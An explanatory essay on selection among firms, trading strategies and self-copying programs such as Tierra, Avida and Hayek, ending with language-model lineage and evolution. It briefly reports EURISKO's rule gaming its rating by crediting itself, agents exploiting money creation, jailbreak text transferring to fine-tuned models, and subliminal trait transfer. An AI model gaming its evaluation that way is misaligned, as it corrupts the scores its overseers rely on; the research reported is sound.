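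In 1953 Milton Friedman drew the stronger conclusion that firms behave as if they maximised their returns. He thought so for much the same reason that an expert billiard player can be said to make shots as if he had solved the equations of motion, since otherwise he would not be an expert. A firm might act from habit, by chance or on any other basis. If its behaviour happened to match what a rational and informed maximiser would do, it would prosper and acquire the resources to expand. If not, it would lose resources and could survive only on money from outside.

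*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a management journal's special issue, describes Friedman's version as the extreme form of the argument. Alchian had claimed only that survivors would be better than their rivals, so the best of ten bad bakeries can survive even if its costs are higher than they need to be. The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected to Friedman's use of the idea. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) reports his view that if selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, economists should build their theory on selection and find out when it leads to maximisation.

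### What does a firm inherit?

Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, attacked Alchian's analogy in 1952. She objected that people decide what a firm will do, whereas an organism inherits its nature. She thought that calling an innovation a chance mutation leaves it unexplained, when the obvious explanation is that somebody was trying to achieve something. Firms can also try to change their environment, for instance by advertising. Clément Levallois, who has studied her criticism in the context of the post-war United States, argues that it reflected her social and cultural values as well as her analysis.

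Deliberate changes to firms do not by themselves rule out natural selection, because Lewontin's conditions for it allow directed variation. Penrose's point about inheritance is harder to answer, because a firm has no parents that fix its character and its managers can change its methods quickly.

In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Sidney Winter asked what conditions would make Friedman's argument work. Inheritance was central to the answer, and Winter complained that economists had not explained how firms preserve successful behaviour or how other firms copy it. Selection can act on habit but not on chance, though Friedman had treated the two as interchangeable. A baker who prices bread by a fixed rule that happens to work will earn more, open a second shop and use the rule there too. A baker who sets prices at random each morning may have an equally good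 year and also open a second shop, but next year's prices will be random in both shops, so expanding won't preserve the prices that worked.

Winter also thought that rivals could not easily learn profitable behaviour from a firm that had hit on it without knowing why it worked, and that weak competition would put little pressure on any firm. Hodgson (1994) notes in *Optimisation and Evolution* that economists still often quoted Friedman's essay, while Winter's reply was much less well known.

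In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Winter and Richard Nelson observed that firms do most things by routine, including hiring, setting prices, ordering stock and deciding how much to spend on research. Experienced staff repeat these routines and teach them to newcomers, so a firm tends to act as it did the year before. Routines therefore serve some of the same functions as genes in organisms. Firms also search for better routines, and the most profitable firms tend to drive others out of business. Nelson and Winter simulated industries in which each firm's next state depended on its present state and on chance. This let them follow an industry as it changed, without assuming that it had settled down.

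Routines resemble genes only loosely. A firm can improve a routine and install the improvement in every new branch, whereas an animal cannot pass on through its genes what it has learned. A growing firm also has no offspring in the ordinary sense. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) build on Nelson and Winter by distinguishing the habits and routines that people copy from the firm, which carries them and succeeds or fails as a whole.

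This means one should count copies of routines rather than firms. When a restaurant chain opens its fortieth branch, its kitchen routine gains a copy although the number of firms stays the same. When a rival hires one of the chain's managers and adopts the routine, the routine gains another copy, but the chain may lose money. A routine can spread through an industry while the firm that invented it goes bankrupt. So when imitation is easy, a routine's fitness can rise while its owner's profits fall.

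### The replicator equation

Economists who model selection usually track each firm's share of the market, and the replicator equation gives the change in that share from one period to the next:

x′ = xf/f̄

Here x is a firm's present market share and x′ is its share in the next period. The firm's growth factor, f, is 1.2 if its sales grow by a fifth. The average growth factor, f̄, weights each firm by its present share. A firm gains share when it grows faster than this average and loses share when it grows more slowly.

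Suppose firms A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market. A's sales stay the same this year, B's grow by a tenth and C's grow by a fifth.

| Firm | Share before | Growth factor | Share × factor | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.467 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.308 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.224 |

The fourth column adds up to 1.07, the average growth factor. Dividing each entry by 1.07 gives the new shares. A's share falls even though it sells the same amount as before.

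If the growth factors never change, B's share rises for about six years, to nearly 33 per cent, and then falls because C has become large enough to pull the average growth factor above B's own factor of 1.1. After twenty years C has 75 per cent of the market, B has 20 per cent and A has 5 per cent.

The calculation assumes that each firm keeps its growth factor from year to year, which is what Winter wanted economists to explain. In the Price equation's terms, all the change comes from selection and none from firms altering themselves. Another difficulty, which Blume and Easley quote from Nelson and Winter, is that the ranking of decision rules by profitability may change with market conditions. For example, charging less than everyone else may work well for one small shop but ruin a whole street of shops that follow the same rule.

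### How strong is selection among firms?

Producers in the same industry differ widely in efficiency, which suggests that markets don't quickly remove the inefficient ones. Chad Syverson reported in his 2011 survey, *What Determines Productivity?*, that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. New and inexperienced plants might account for some of this gap, since an industry can gain weak entrants as fast as it loses them. A better test of market selection is whether more efficient firms grow at the expense of the others.

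According to several theories, an efficient firm earns a higher margin and uses the money to expand, because outside finance is hard to get. *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, by Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, tested this on large samples of Italian and French industrial firms. More efficient firms were more profitable, and the differences in profitability lasted for years. But growth had a much weaker relationship, if any, with either productivity or profitability. The result held across industries and in both countries.

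An industry's productivity can rise because its firms improve or because the better firms take a larger share. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, separated the two for manufacturing in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and examined how a firm's relative productivity affected its growth. They found that a firm's growth depended more on how much it had recently improved relative to its rivals than on how far ahead it already was, but the overall link between relative productivity and growth was weak in all four countries. Selection had a stronger effect on small and medium-sized firms than on large ones.

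Firms, like Moravec's robots, can earn money without being copied. The owners of an efficient firm may take its profits as dividends, buy a business in another industry or prefer to keep the firm small.

Weak selection can still change an industry, given enough time. In the example above, C overtakes A in the sixth year. If the growth factors were 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 instead, C would need 47 years. In that time the products, the managers and the law would probably all change, and the ranking of the firms might too. *Evolutionary Logics* describes models by Carroll and Harrison in which competition among organisations took a very long time to approach a steady state, and weaker strategies often persisted because they were established early. At any given time, such an industry would include many firms that selection had not yet removed and some that it would never remove.

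These results don't rule out selection. It can act through survival as well as growth, since the worst firms might close even if good firms don't grow. Measuring that effect requires looking at which firms survive and defining "good" carefully.

### What profit rewards

Most studies measure productivity by dividing the value of a firm's sales by its inputs, because they have no data on prices. This can make a firm look more productive just because it charges more. Suppose one concrete plant makes 110 loads a week and sells them at $90 each, while another uses the same labour and materials to make 100 loads and sells them at $100 each. The second plant looks more productive because it takes in $10,000 to the first plant's $9,900, even though the first makes 10 per cent more concrete.

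Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided the problem by studying industries where they could see each plant's quantities and prices separately. Plants that produced more output from the same inputs tended to charge less, while those that earned more revenue from the same inputs tended to charge more. Efficiency and strong demand each helped a plant survive. Because the two tend to occur in different plants, a measure that combines them makes each look less important than it is. Earlier researchers had therefore understated how much technical efficiency matters and missed how far loyal or captive customers can protect an inefficient plant.

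The market in this study selects for profitability, which depends only partly on productivity. A plant might charge a high price because its concrete is better, or because it is the only plant within an hour's drive and concrete sets too quickly for builders to buy it from farther away. Both raise profits, but only the better concrete is an adaptation that a rival could usefully copy.

When a product's profit doesn't depend on its quality, the market can favour the worse design. Suppose two kettles cost the same to make and sell at the same price, but one lasts five years and the other ten. A thousand households own each kind and replace a broken kettle with another of the same kind. The makers will sell 200 of the short-lived kettles a year and only 100 of the durable ones. A manufacturer that continues whichever design sells more will continue the one that breaks sooner. Buyers can prevent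 this by paying more for the durable kettle, but only if they can find out which one it is before they buy.

Luck can have a similar effect. *Evolutionary Logics* summarises a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's results depend on its skill and on random noise, which persists from one period to the next and occasionally takes extreme values. Over time, the very best results come increasingly from firms with extreme luck rather than high skill, so selection by results can work against the most skilled firms. This is a model, not a measurement of real firms, but it weakens Friedman's assumption that selection must favour the best behaviour given enough time.

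Size can also protect a firm. The same introduction describes Barnett's theory of "compensatory fitness", in which large organisations have institutional advantages that keep them alive even when they compete badly. Small ones lack this protection, so those that survive tend to be strong competitors. Barnett predicted and found that the large survivors put less competitive pressure on others. They were fit in the biologist's sense, because they lasted, but they owed this more to their position than to what they did for customers.

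### Trading programs and their capital

A program that buys and sells on a financial market by fixed rules depends on its profits more directly than most machines do, and it makes or loses money within days or even seconds. If it earns 10 per cent on a million dollars and reinvests the gain, it can trade with $1.1 million in the next period. If it keeps losing, it eventually has nothing to trade with. Capital therefore takes the place of offspring. The share of the market's money that follows a given set of rules corresponds to a type's share of a biological population, and the replicator equation applies with returns as growth factors.

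Because gains and losses compound, the program with the highest average profit may still die out. Suppose a trade is equally likely to gain 50 per cent or lose 40 per cent of the sum at risk, for an average gain of 5 per cent. A program that risks all its capital every time multiplies it by 1.5 after a gain and by 0.6 after a loss. One of each leaves it with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what it had, so over many trades its capital will almost certainly shrink to nearly nothing. A program that risks a quarter of its capital each time multiplies it by 1.125 or 0.9, so one of each leaves it with 1.0125 times what it had. This second program earns less on average per trade but grows in the long run. Running a thousand copies of the first program would not help if they all made the same trades, since they would win and lose together.

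Blume and Easley asked which owners and investors survive in such a process. They began with an economy that has no capital market, so every firm must pay for its inputs out of retained earnings. Workers supply inputs, and each capitalist owns one firm and decides how much of its revenue to consume and how much to reinvest. Survival depends on the return on investment multiplied by the owner's patience, meaning how much the owner values future consumption compared with consumption now. If two owners are equally patient, a firm that maximises profit drives out one that consistently earns a lower return, so Friedman was right about this case.

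An owner who earns a lower return can still accumulate more capital if she is patient enough to keep more of it invested. If she keeps 97 per cent of her capital invested each year and earns 6 per cent on it, it grows by a factor of 0.97 × 1.06, or about 1.028, a year. Another owner earns 12 per cent but keeps only 90 per cent invested, so her capital grows by a factor of 0.90 × 1.12, or about 1.008. If they start with the same amount, the first will have about 2.7 times as much as the second after fifty years.

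Blume and Easley found that even when only profit maximisers remained, the economy might not settle into the efficient state that textbooks describe. As successful firms grow, they produce more, prices change, and a different kind of firm becomes the most profitable. If prices respond strongly enough to output, firms' shares can cycle or move without ever repeating, and the economy may produce less than its resources allow. Friedman's argument needs selection both to eliminate firms that don't maximise profit and to lead to the textbook result, but in these examples it does only the first.

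Blume and Easley then added a capital market. If all investors have rational expectations, nobody funds a badly run firm, so selection has no such firms to remove. If investors disagree about which firms will be profitable, bad firms can get funding, and they will disappear only if the investors who believe in them run out of money. In some of the examples these investors never run out, because their wealth grows despite their mistaken beliefs, and they keep funding firms that could not have survived on their own earnings. Friedman had mentioned outside funding as an exception to his rule, but it is an ordinary way to finance a firm in an economy with a stock exchange and banks.

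The physicist and economist J. Doyne Farmer took the biological comparison further in *Market Force, Ecology and Evolution* (2002). He treated a trading strategy as a species, the capital that follows it as its population, and the movement of capital between strategies as selection. Strategies affect one another by changing prices when they trade, much as species affect one another through food. A strategy also becomes less profitable as more capital follows it. Suppose a program exploits a recurring error in prices that is worth a million dollars a year. It earns 20 per cent on $5 million of capital but only 2 per cent on $50 million, and less after trading costs, because the error is still worth only a million dollars. Its growth factor falls as its share rises, so it will not take over the market as firm C did.

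In *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (2021), Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer simulated three kinds of trader. Value investors buy what seems cheap compared with its likely earnings, trend followers buy what has been rising, and noise traders buy and sell roughly at random. Each strategy's returns depended strongly on how much money followed each of the three. Without noise, the market would have moved slowly towards an efficient balance. With as much uncertainty as in real markets, returns were such a poor guide to which strategy was better that the market spent long periods away from that balance. At the balance point, more money in any one strategy raised the returns of the other two.

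These models explain how money moves among existing strategies, but they explain less about descent, because a program can manage ten times as much capital without being copied. A fund manager who gives more money to the programs that did well and closes the rest acts like Darwin's owner of pointers, who breeds from his best dogs. But a program that reinvests its own profits gains capital without anyone choosing it. New strategies come from programmers who alter old ones, combine them or take an idea to another firm, and how closely a new program resembles its profitable predecessor depends on what they keep.

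## Have programs evolved when they had to earn their running time?

Trading programs depend on programmers for new versions, but a program can also be written to copy itself. Around 1990 Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, filled a simulated computer with self-copying programs and let them compete for processor time. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) explained why he left the copying to the programs. If the simulator did the copying, its author would have to decide in advance what kinds of program to copy, and Ray thought such artificial selection could "never be as creative as natural selection".

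### Tierra and its parasites

Ray's simulated computer, Tierra, had memory for 60,000 instructions. He started each run with a single program of 80 instructions that could only find its own beginning and end, reserve a free block of memory and copy itself there. Each copy received its own simulated processor and began copying itself too.

Offspring inherited their parent's list of instructions, with occasional errors. The system flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between one in twelve and one in thirty copies of the first program contained an error. When memory was about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs from the front of a queue. New programs joined at the back and moved forward when they made errors, so old and faulty ones were usually deleted first.

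Tierra's programs did not have to earn their processor time. The system gave each one a slice in turn, whatever it had done with the last. But if all the slices were the same length, a short program could copy itself in fewer turns than a long one and leave more offspring, as it could have by earning extra time.

The first programs to save a lot of time did so by using their neighbours' code. A mutation in instruction 42 of the original program could turn the label on its copying routine into the label that marked the end of the program. The mutant then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, so its offspring had no copying routine and could not reproduce alone. But Tierra let programs run code in one another's memory, though they could not write there, so the short program could use the copying routine of a longer one nearby.

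Ray called these programs parasites. They did their hosts no direct harm but competed with them for memory. When hosts became rare, most parasites had no copying routine within reach, so they made errors and the reaper killed them, and the hosts recovered. Some hosts of 79 instructions were immune until a parasite of 51 instructions overcame their immunity. Other hosts became "hyper-parasites", which kept control of a parasite's processor when it ran their copying routine and made it copy them instead. After the hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, programs of 61 instructions appeared that could reproduce only beside others like themselves. Cheaters of 27 instructions then settled between these neighbours and captured their processors.

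The programs in Tierra met all of Lewontin's conditions, and nobody chose the winners or planned the parasites, so Tierra is good evidence that programs can evolve by natural selection. It is weaker evidence about earning a living, because the successful programs copied themselves faster or took processor time from others, and none did anything a customer would pay for.

The parasites also helped keep the population varied. In one experiment, Ray turned mutation off and put hosts of 20 sizes together. Only eight sizes remained after 30 million executed instructions. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite, 16 sizes, including the parasite's, remained after 35 million.

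In longer runs, he gave programs processor time in proportion to their length, so that being short was no longer an advantage. The common programs stayed at around 80 instructions for hundreds of millions of steps, then programs of 400 to 800 instructions replaced them within one or two million steps. Two of these populations later died out. Their programs had grown about ten times longer while the error rate per instruction stayed the same, so probably few could still copy themselves accurately, which Arthur would call crossing the error threshold.

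### Nine paid tasks in Avida

Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, let programs earn extra processor time by performing logic operations. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started each population with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen of the instructions copied the program, and the rest did nothing.

Every program received a basic allowance of processor time in proportion to its length, and it could multiply that allowance by performing any of nine operations. The two easiest doubled it. The hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of binary digits and writes a 1 wherever they agree, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The programs had only one logical instruction, and they had to use it at least five times, in the right arrangement, to perform EQU. Each operation earned a program a bonus only once in its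 life, but the bonuses multiplied together. A program that performed all nine would get about 34 million times as much processor time as one of the same length that performed none.

When a program in Avida finished copying itself, the system put the offspring in a randomly chosen cell next to the parent, or in the parent's own cell, and the previous occupant died. Avida did not remove programs for earning too little running time. Programs that earned little disappeared because others usually overwrote them before they had left many copies.

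Lenski and colleagues ran each population for about 16,000 generations, measured by the first program's rate of copying. They also varied which operations paid:

| Operations that earned extra time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations covered all 36 ways of removing the reward for one or two of the easier operations, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once in every case, so no single easier operation was essential. It evolved in 34 per cent of these populations, against 46 per cent when every operation was rewarded, a difference small enough to be chance. When only EQU was rewarded, it never evolved, even though these populations produced more different programs, averaging 21.5 million each against 12.2 million when every operation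 was rewarded.

The easier operations mattered because programs reused their instructions to perform EQU. In one population traced step by step, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Twenty-two of those 35 were also used in easier operations. A single mutation completed the set, but nearly all the other instructions were already in place because they had been useful for something else.

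Programs sometimes got worse before they evolved EQU. In the same population, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform an easier operation and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this less fit genome. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform it, so EQU had depended on that mutation.

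The experiment supports Arthur's point that the intermediate steps may have to work. It also shows how much the outcome depends on whoever sets the rewards. In 20 of the 23 successful populations, the mutation that completed EQU would have done more harm than good if EQU had earned no reward. The researchers influenced what evolved by setting rewards that any program could earn, but unlike dog breeders, they didn't choose which programs reproduced.

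### Why did the novelty stop?

In the population that the researchers traced, the winning lineage could eventually perform all nine operations. Its programs could still become more efficient at copying, but there was no tenth operation that would earn them more running time. Tierra had no list of rewarded tasks, yet evolution slowed down there too. Ray had defined life as something that copies itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new forms. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* (2005) concludes that Tierra's programs don't meet his definition, because in Tierra and similar systems, measures of adaptive success rise for a while and then level off.

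The usual explanation is that a simple world gives the programs only so much to adapt to. Avida gives programs extra running time for performing certain operations, which *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (Standish, 2002) described as an attempt to solve this problem by making the environment more complex. This can delay the point at which evolution stalls, but people have to keep adding tasks. In a forest, new species themselves make the environment more complex, because each can be food, shelter or a danger to others. Tierra's parasites had some of this effect, since each new defence created an opportunity to evolve a way round it.

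Tim Taylor, who built a similar system called Cosmos, observed in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) that programs in Tierra and Avida cannot write in one another's memory. This rule stops them from destroying each other, but it also limits how they can interact. Taylor noted too that digital programs do not decay. If they did, they would have to repair themselves to survive, as organisms do, and the system might not need an arbitrary rule like the reaper's queue. It is unknown whether that would also make evolution open-ended.

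Researchers have since tried richer ecologies, different forms of selection and programs that mutate in more useful ways. One method, novelty search, drops the need to earn and keeps whatever differs most from what came before. It continues to produce new things without any evident pressure to adapt, so novelty alone is not the hard part. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), the introduction to a journal's special issue, concluded that artificial-life models still could not match the open-endedness of biological evolution, and that nobody understood its causes well enough to engineer it.

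Another approach lets digital cells evolve into many-celled bodies. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) follows one such population in Moreno and Ofria's DISHTINY system to examine how new forms, greater complexity and better adaptation are related. Open-ended systems have long been hard to build, which the paper takes as a sign that biologists may be missing something basic about natural evolution.

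### Rules that pay one another

An Avida program performed each operation alone and was rewarded at once. Many useful tasks need a chain of steps by different specialists and are rewarded only at the end, which makes it hard to tell which steps deserve the credit. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, tried to solve this problem by making simple rules trade with one another. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) compares each rule to a "middleman" who buys from suppliers and sells to consumers.

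Each rule has a condition and an action, such as "if the light is red, stop", and a number called its strength, which serves as its money. When several rules fit the situation, they bid, and the highest bidders act. A rule's bid is c × r × s, where c is a small constant, r measures how specific the rule's condition is and s is its strength. If c is 1/8, r is 2 and s is 80, the rule bids 20. If it wins, it pays the 20 to the rules that set up the situation, and its strength falls to 60. If the rule that acts next pays it 24, its strength rises to 84.

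The outside world pays only the rules active when a reward arrives. Those rules gain strength and make larger bids the next time, which go to the rules that acted before them. The money moves back one step each time the sequence runs, so a reward takes about ten repetitions to reach a rule ten steps from the end. Holland showed that a rule cannot easily profit by sending the right message without doing its share of the work. The next rule also checks the state of the world, and if the work hasn't been done, it doesn't act and pays nothing, so the rule that sent the message loses its bid each time.

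Competition can even help the rule that loses. A general rule is often wrong in special cases. A more specific rule outbids it in those cases, so the general rule doesn't pay for a mistake.

Trading of this kind only redistributes strength among existing rules. To make the rules evolve, Holland used a separate procedure that makes new rules out of strong ones, while bankrupt rules disappear. The new rules inherit parts of the old rules' conditions and actions, and what the old rules earn affects which parts get passed on.

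In this scheme, all the rules that are active when a reward arrives share it equally, so a rule can profit even if its action does harm. The total amount of money can also change, because, as Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001) pointed out in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, rules can gain strength that comes from neither another rule nor an outside reward.

### Making theft impossible

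Mark Miller and Eric Drexler thought software could have better markets than people do. They called their proposal "agoric" computing, after the agora, the ancient Greek marketplace. In *Markets and Computation*, they imagined programs serving different owners across a network, with authors collecting royalties and users deciding what to buy.

In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) asked what behaviour would spread under different rules. Animals can take what they need by force, so predators and prey evolve what the paper calls "teeth and armor". In an ideal market, nobody can take anything without the owner's consent, so participants succeed by producing something others want and being wary of fraud. Human laws prevent theft imperfectly, but a computer can make it impossible. Tierra, three years later, resembled the animal case because its programs could run one another's code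 without paying.

Miller and Drexler's example of what goes wrong was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Its rules of thumb created other rules and rated how interesting they were, and rules with higher ratings got more processor time. One rule reached the highest rating just by adding its own name to the list of creators of whatever the system rated highly. Miller and Drexler proposed to prevent this by making rules pay each other in a currency that none of them could create. A group of rules that only rated one another highly could then pass money around but not gain any, and it would run out as it paid for processor time.

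They expected markets to have another advantage over biological evolution. A species usually cannot get worse for many generations to become better later, but an investor can fund a product that isn't profitable yet. In Avida, a lineage had to survive its damaging mutation by luck, whereas an investor who understood EQU could have paid for the missing steps.

Human markets select business methods only indirectly, because the money goes to the firm that uses a method. Miller and Drexler suggested that in software, a successful program could own the money itself, rent more processor time and make altered copies of itself. They described their conclusions as hypotheses to test and still expected fraud and monopolies. They also expected people to remain the final source of funds, so programs would prosper by doing what people would pay for.

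### Hayek's economy of agents

Eric Baum, a computer scientist at the NEC Research Institute in Princeton, built an economy of this kind and named it Hayek, after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that prices let people use knowledge that no central authority could collect. Baum described the first version in 1996 in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*. The fullest experiments are in Baum and Durdanovic's *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000), where they tested Hayek mainly on stacking coloured blocks.

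The task was to copy the order of colours in one stack by moving blocks among three others, one at a time. If the stack had ten blocks, a perfect copy earned 10 and anything less earned nothing. Hayek's agents were small programs that took turns to own the whole problem. At each step they held an auction. The winner paid the previous owner, moved some blocks, and then received either the next owner's payment or the final reward. With three agents and a stack of ten blocks, the payments might look like this:

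| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the wrong blocks | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Stacks the right ones | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Declares the task finished | 8 | 10 | 2 |

An agent early in the chain can profit by improving the state of the problem and selling it for more than it paid, even if it never receives the reward itself. An agent that buys the problem for 8 and scatters half the blocks loses 4 if the highest bid is then only 4.

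An agent with more than ten times the standard starting capital created a mutated copy of itself, gave the copy its starting capital, and then took about a tenth of the copy's profits. Agents paid a small tax on the computing they used. If an agent's wealth fell below the starting capital, the system deleted it and gave the remaining money to the agent that had created it. Agents inherited their program, earned money by improving the state of the problem, and died if they lost money, which is how Friedman imagined selection among firms.

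Conservation of money mattered because payments between agents then add up to zero, so the agents as a group can gain only what the outside world pays them. A newcomer that grows rich without bringing in more reward must therefore be taking money from other agents. Those that make only profitable trades will refuse to trade with it, and the rest will go broke. Baum and Durdanovic tested this by breaking the rule. Whenever agents could create money, they evolved to exploit that and did not solve the hard problems. When money drained out too quickly, the economy collapsed into nearly random agents.

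Property rights mattered for a related reason. An agent that owned the problem could keep it by outbidding the others, which cost nothing because it paid itself. In one set of runs, the researchers picked the winner at random, giving higher bids better odds. An agent could then lose the problem to a lower bidder, so a good move no longer reliably paid. These runs never solved stacks of more than six blocks.

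With the rules intact, Hayek solved nearly all the problems with 100 blocks and, in the best run, almost 90 per cent of those with 200. The other methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried got no further than problems with eight blocks. A typical successful population had a thousand or more agents. Most of them stacked blocks, a few cleared wrong blocks, and a few declared the task finished.

These results depended on an instruction the researchers had given the agents, which counted how many blocks were already correct. Without it, Hayek reached about 50 blocks. When the researchers made it easier for agents to combine two alternative pieces of code, the agents evolved the counting procedure themselves, but it ran so slowly that after a week the system could reliably solve only 20 blocks.

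Hayek succeeded without any payment for partly finished stacks. This seems to conflict with the result from Avida, but Hayek's training began with a single block and moved on to taller stacks only as the agents improved. The easy problems gave the agents early successes to build on, as easy operations had in Avida. Baum (1999) reported in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* that an earlier version, which did need payment for partial progress, could solve stacks of any height if it was also given some simple features of the problem.

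Baum and Durdanovic also tried agents that specialised in creating other agents and lived on a share of their profits, much as Miller and Drexler had suggested. After a week, these runs did 30 to 50 per cent better than comparison runs in which random mutants replaced the agents the specialists created. But the specialists needed so much computing that the system did no better than the simpler version. Hayek learned to solve about half of a Rubik's cube and then stopped improving.

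Other researchers had trouble repeating the success. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version, Hayek4, with some changes, and it typically stalled at stacks of five blocks, even though a better solution existed. Five agents that Baum and Durdanovic had reported as a complete solution reached 30 blocks within 1,000 problems when the researchers installed them by hand. But progress slowed sharply once the agents could have offspring, even without mutation. The rules guaranteed that new agents would win their first auctions, which probably disrupted a team that already worked.

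### When a language model writes the mutations

Random changes ruin most programs, but a language model (an AI model that reads and writes text) can propose changes that are likely to make sense. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Hayek with agents that all use the same language model. The agents differ in their prompts, the written instructions that tell the model when to act and what to do. The winner of each auction pays the previous winner, as in Hayek, and every agent also pays rent. The system removes any agent whose wealth falls below zero.

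New agents come from two sources. Wealthy agents produce slightly altered copies of their prompts. Bankrupt agents also leave successors, because the language model writes an amended prompt that tries to correct what went wrong. In a test on questions about company accounts, Qi and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | Average score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5 |
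| No auctions | 48.0 |
| No altered copies of wealthy agents | 33.5 |
| No replacements for bankrupt agents | 26.0 |
| One agent with all the tools | 45.0 |

The biggest drop came when failed agents left no successors. Failure here prompts a repair, whereas in Tierra or Hayek it ends a program's own chance to reproduce. Such repair is directed variation, and it resembles learning from mistakes more than natural selection. The altered copies of wealthy agents clearly mattered too, so the improvement had at least two causes.

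On a set of mathematics problems, the best run raised the score of a small model's agents from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent, above the 51.9 per cent the same model scored when it worked on each problem alone. The average run reached only 43.9 per cent. As with Hayek, the order of the problems mattered. Agents that started with easy ones finished at about 57 per cent, and those that started with hard ones at about 47. Qi and colleagues also added an agent with access to every tool to the company-accounts test, to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single agent, while several kinds of specialist kept growing.

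Other systems use language models to evolve programs without any internal economy. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically and keeps high-scoring versions as starting points for more changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI published later that month, applies the same idea to a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The agent's score on one set of programming tasks rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The system also keeps weaker versions, because one may lead to something better, as the damaged program in Avida did.

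Successors include OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, and Group-Evolving Agents (2026), in which agents from different lineages also share what they have learned. Qi and colleagues compared both with their own economy. On the task of making data transfer between computers cheaper, the economy's programs had an average cost of 673, against 930 for OpenEvolve's. On the questions about company accounts, the economy scored 60 per cent after training and Group-Evolving Agents scored 50 per cent.

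In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, descendants inherit code, and a test score takes the place of income. People choose the test, so they act like Darwin's methodical breeder, who selects toward a standard, though here a computer applies it. A program that scores badly is less likely to become a parent, but it doesn't run out of money, because the experimenters pay for the computing. They also pay for it in Economy of Minds, where an agent's wealth helps determine whether the system keeps and copies its prompt but can't buy processor time. In the Spore.fun experiment, agents needed real money, which could buy processor time.

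## Do today's AI models inherit traits from one another?

The agents in Economy of Minds inherited prompts, but the underlying language model never changed. Models have ancestors too, because developers often make a new model by altering the weights of an old one. Weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training, and a model consists mainly of them. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, held about 2.67 million public models on 28 February 2026, according to *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). These models vary a great deal, but whether they also inherit traits depends on how developers make new models from old ones and on what counts as an individual.

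### How one model descends from another

The simplest way for one model to inherit another's traits is to copy its weights. The copy has every trait of the original, so copying gives perfect heredity but no new variation.

In fine-tuning, a developer copies a model's weights and trains the copy on new data, such as medical questions. The copy, or child, starts with everything its parent learned. Training on a text raises the probability the model gives to that text. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) showed that a child inherits this increase from its parent. Children also inherit weaknesses. Text crafted to make a base model misbehave tends to work better on that model's fine-tuned descendants than text crafted on an unrelated model does.

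Fine-tuning resembles asexual reproduction with mutation, except that the variation is directed, because the developer chooses the new data for a purpose. The parent model's file also stays unchanged, so developers can make more offspring from it years after people have stopped using it.

Developers can also merge two or more models, most simply by averaging their weights. This is the nearest thing to sexual reproduction, but an animal inherits whole genes from each parent, while averaging blends the parents' weights. If a weight is 2 in one model and 4 in the other, the child gets 3, and neither original value can be recovered from it. Random merging in pairs would halve the variance of each weight every generation, so the models would soon be too similar for selection to have much effect unless fine-tuning kept adding differences. Before biologists understood genes, many thought all inheritance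 worked by blending, and this loss of variation was a serious problem for Darwin's theory.

Merging usually works only between related models. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a shared starting point perhaps the most critical requirement. Two networks trained from different random starts may do the same job with their internal parts arranged differently, so averaging them mixes parts that don't correspond. Models fine-tuned from the same base keep its arrangement. The barrier is a little like the one between species, except that merging usually requires close relatives, which many animals avoid as mates. Developers who have fine-tuned several versions of a model for one task often average them instead of keeping only the best (*Model Merging*, 2026), so blending replaces a round of selection.

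In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's traits, including some that nobody meant to pass on, even though it receives none of the teacher's weights. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues took a teacher that preferred owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on the lists came to prefer owls too, but only if it had the same base model as the teacher.

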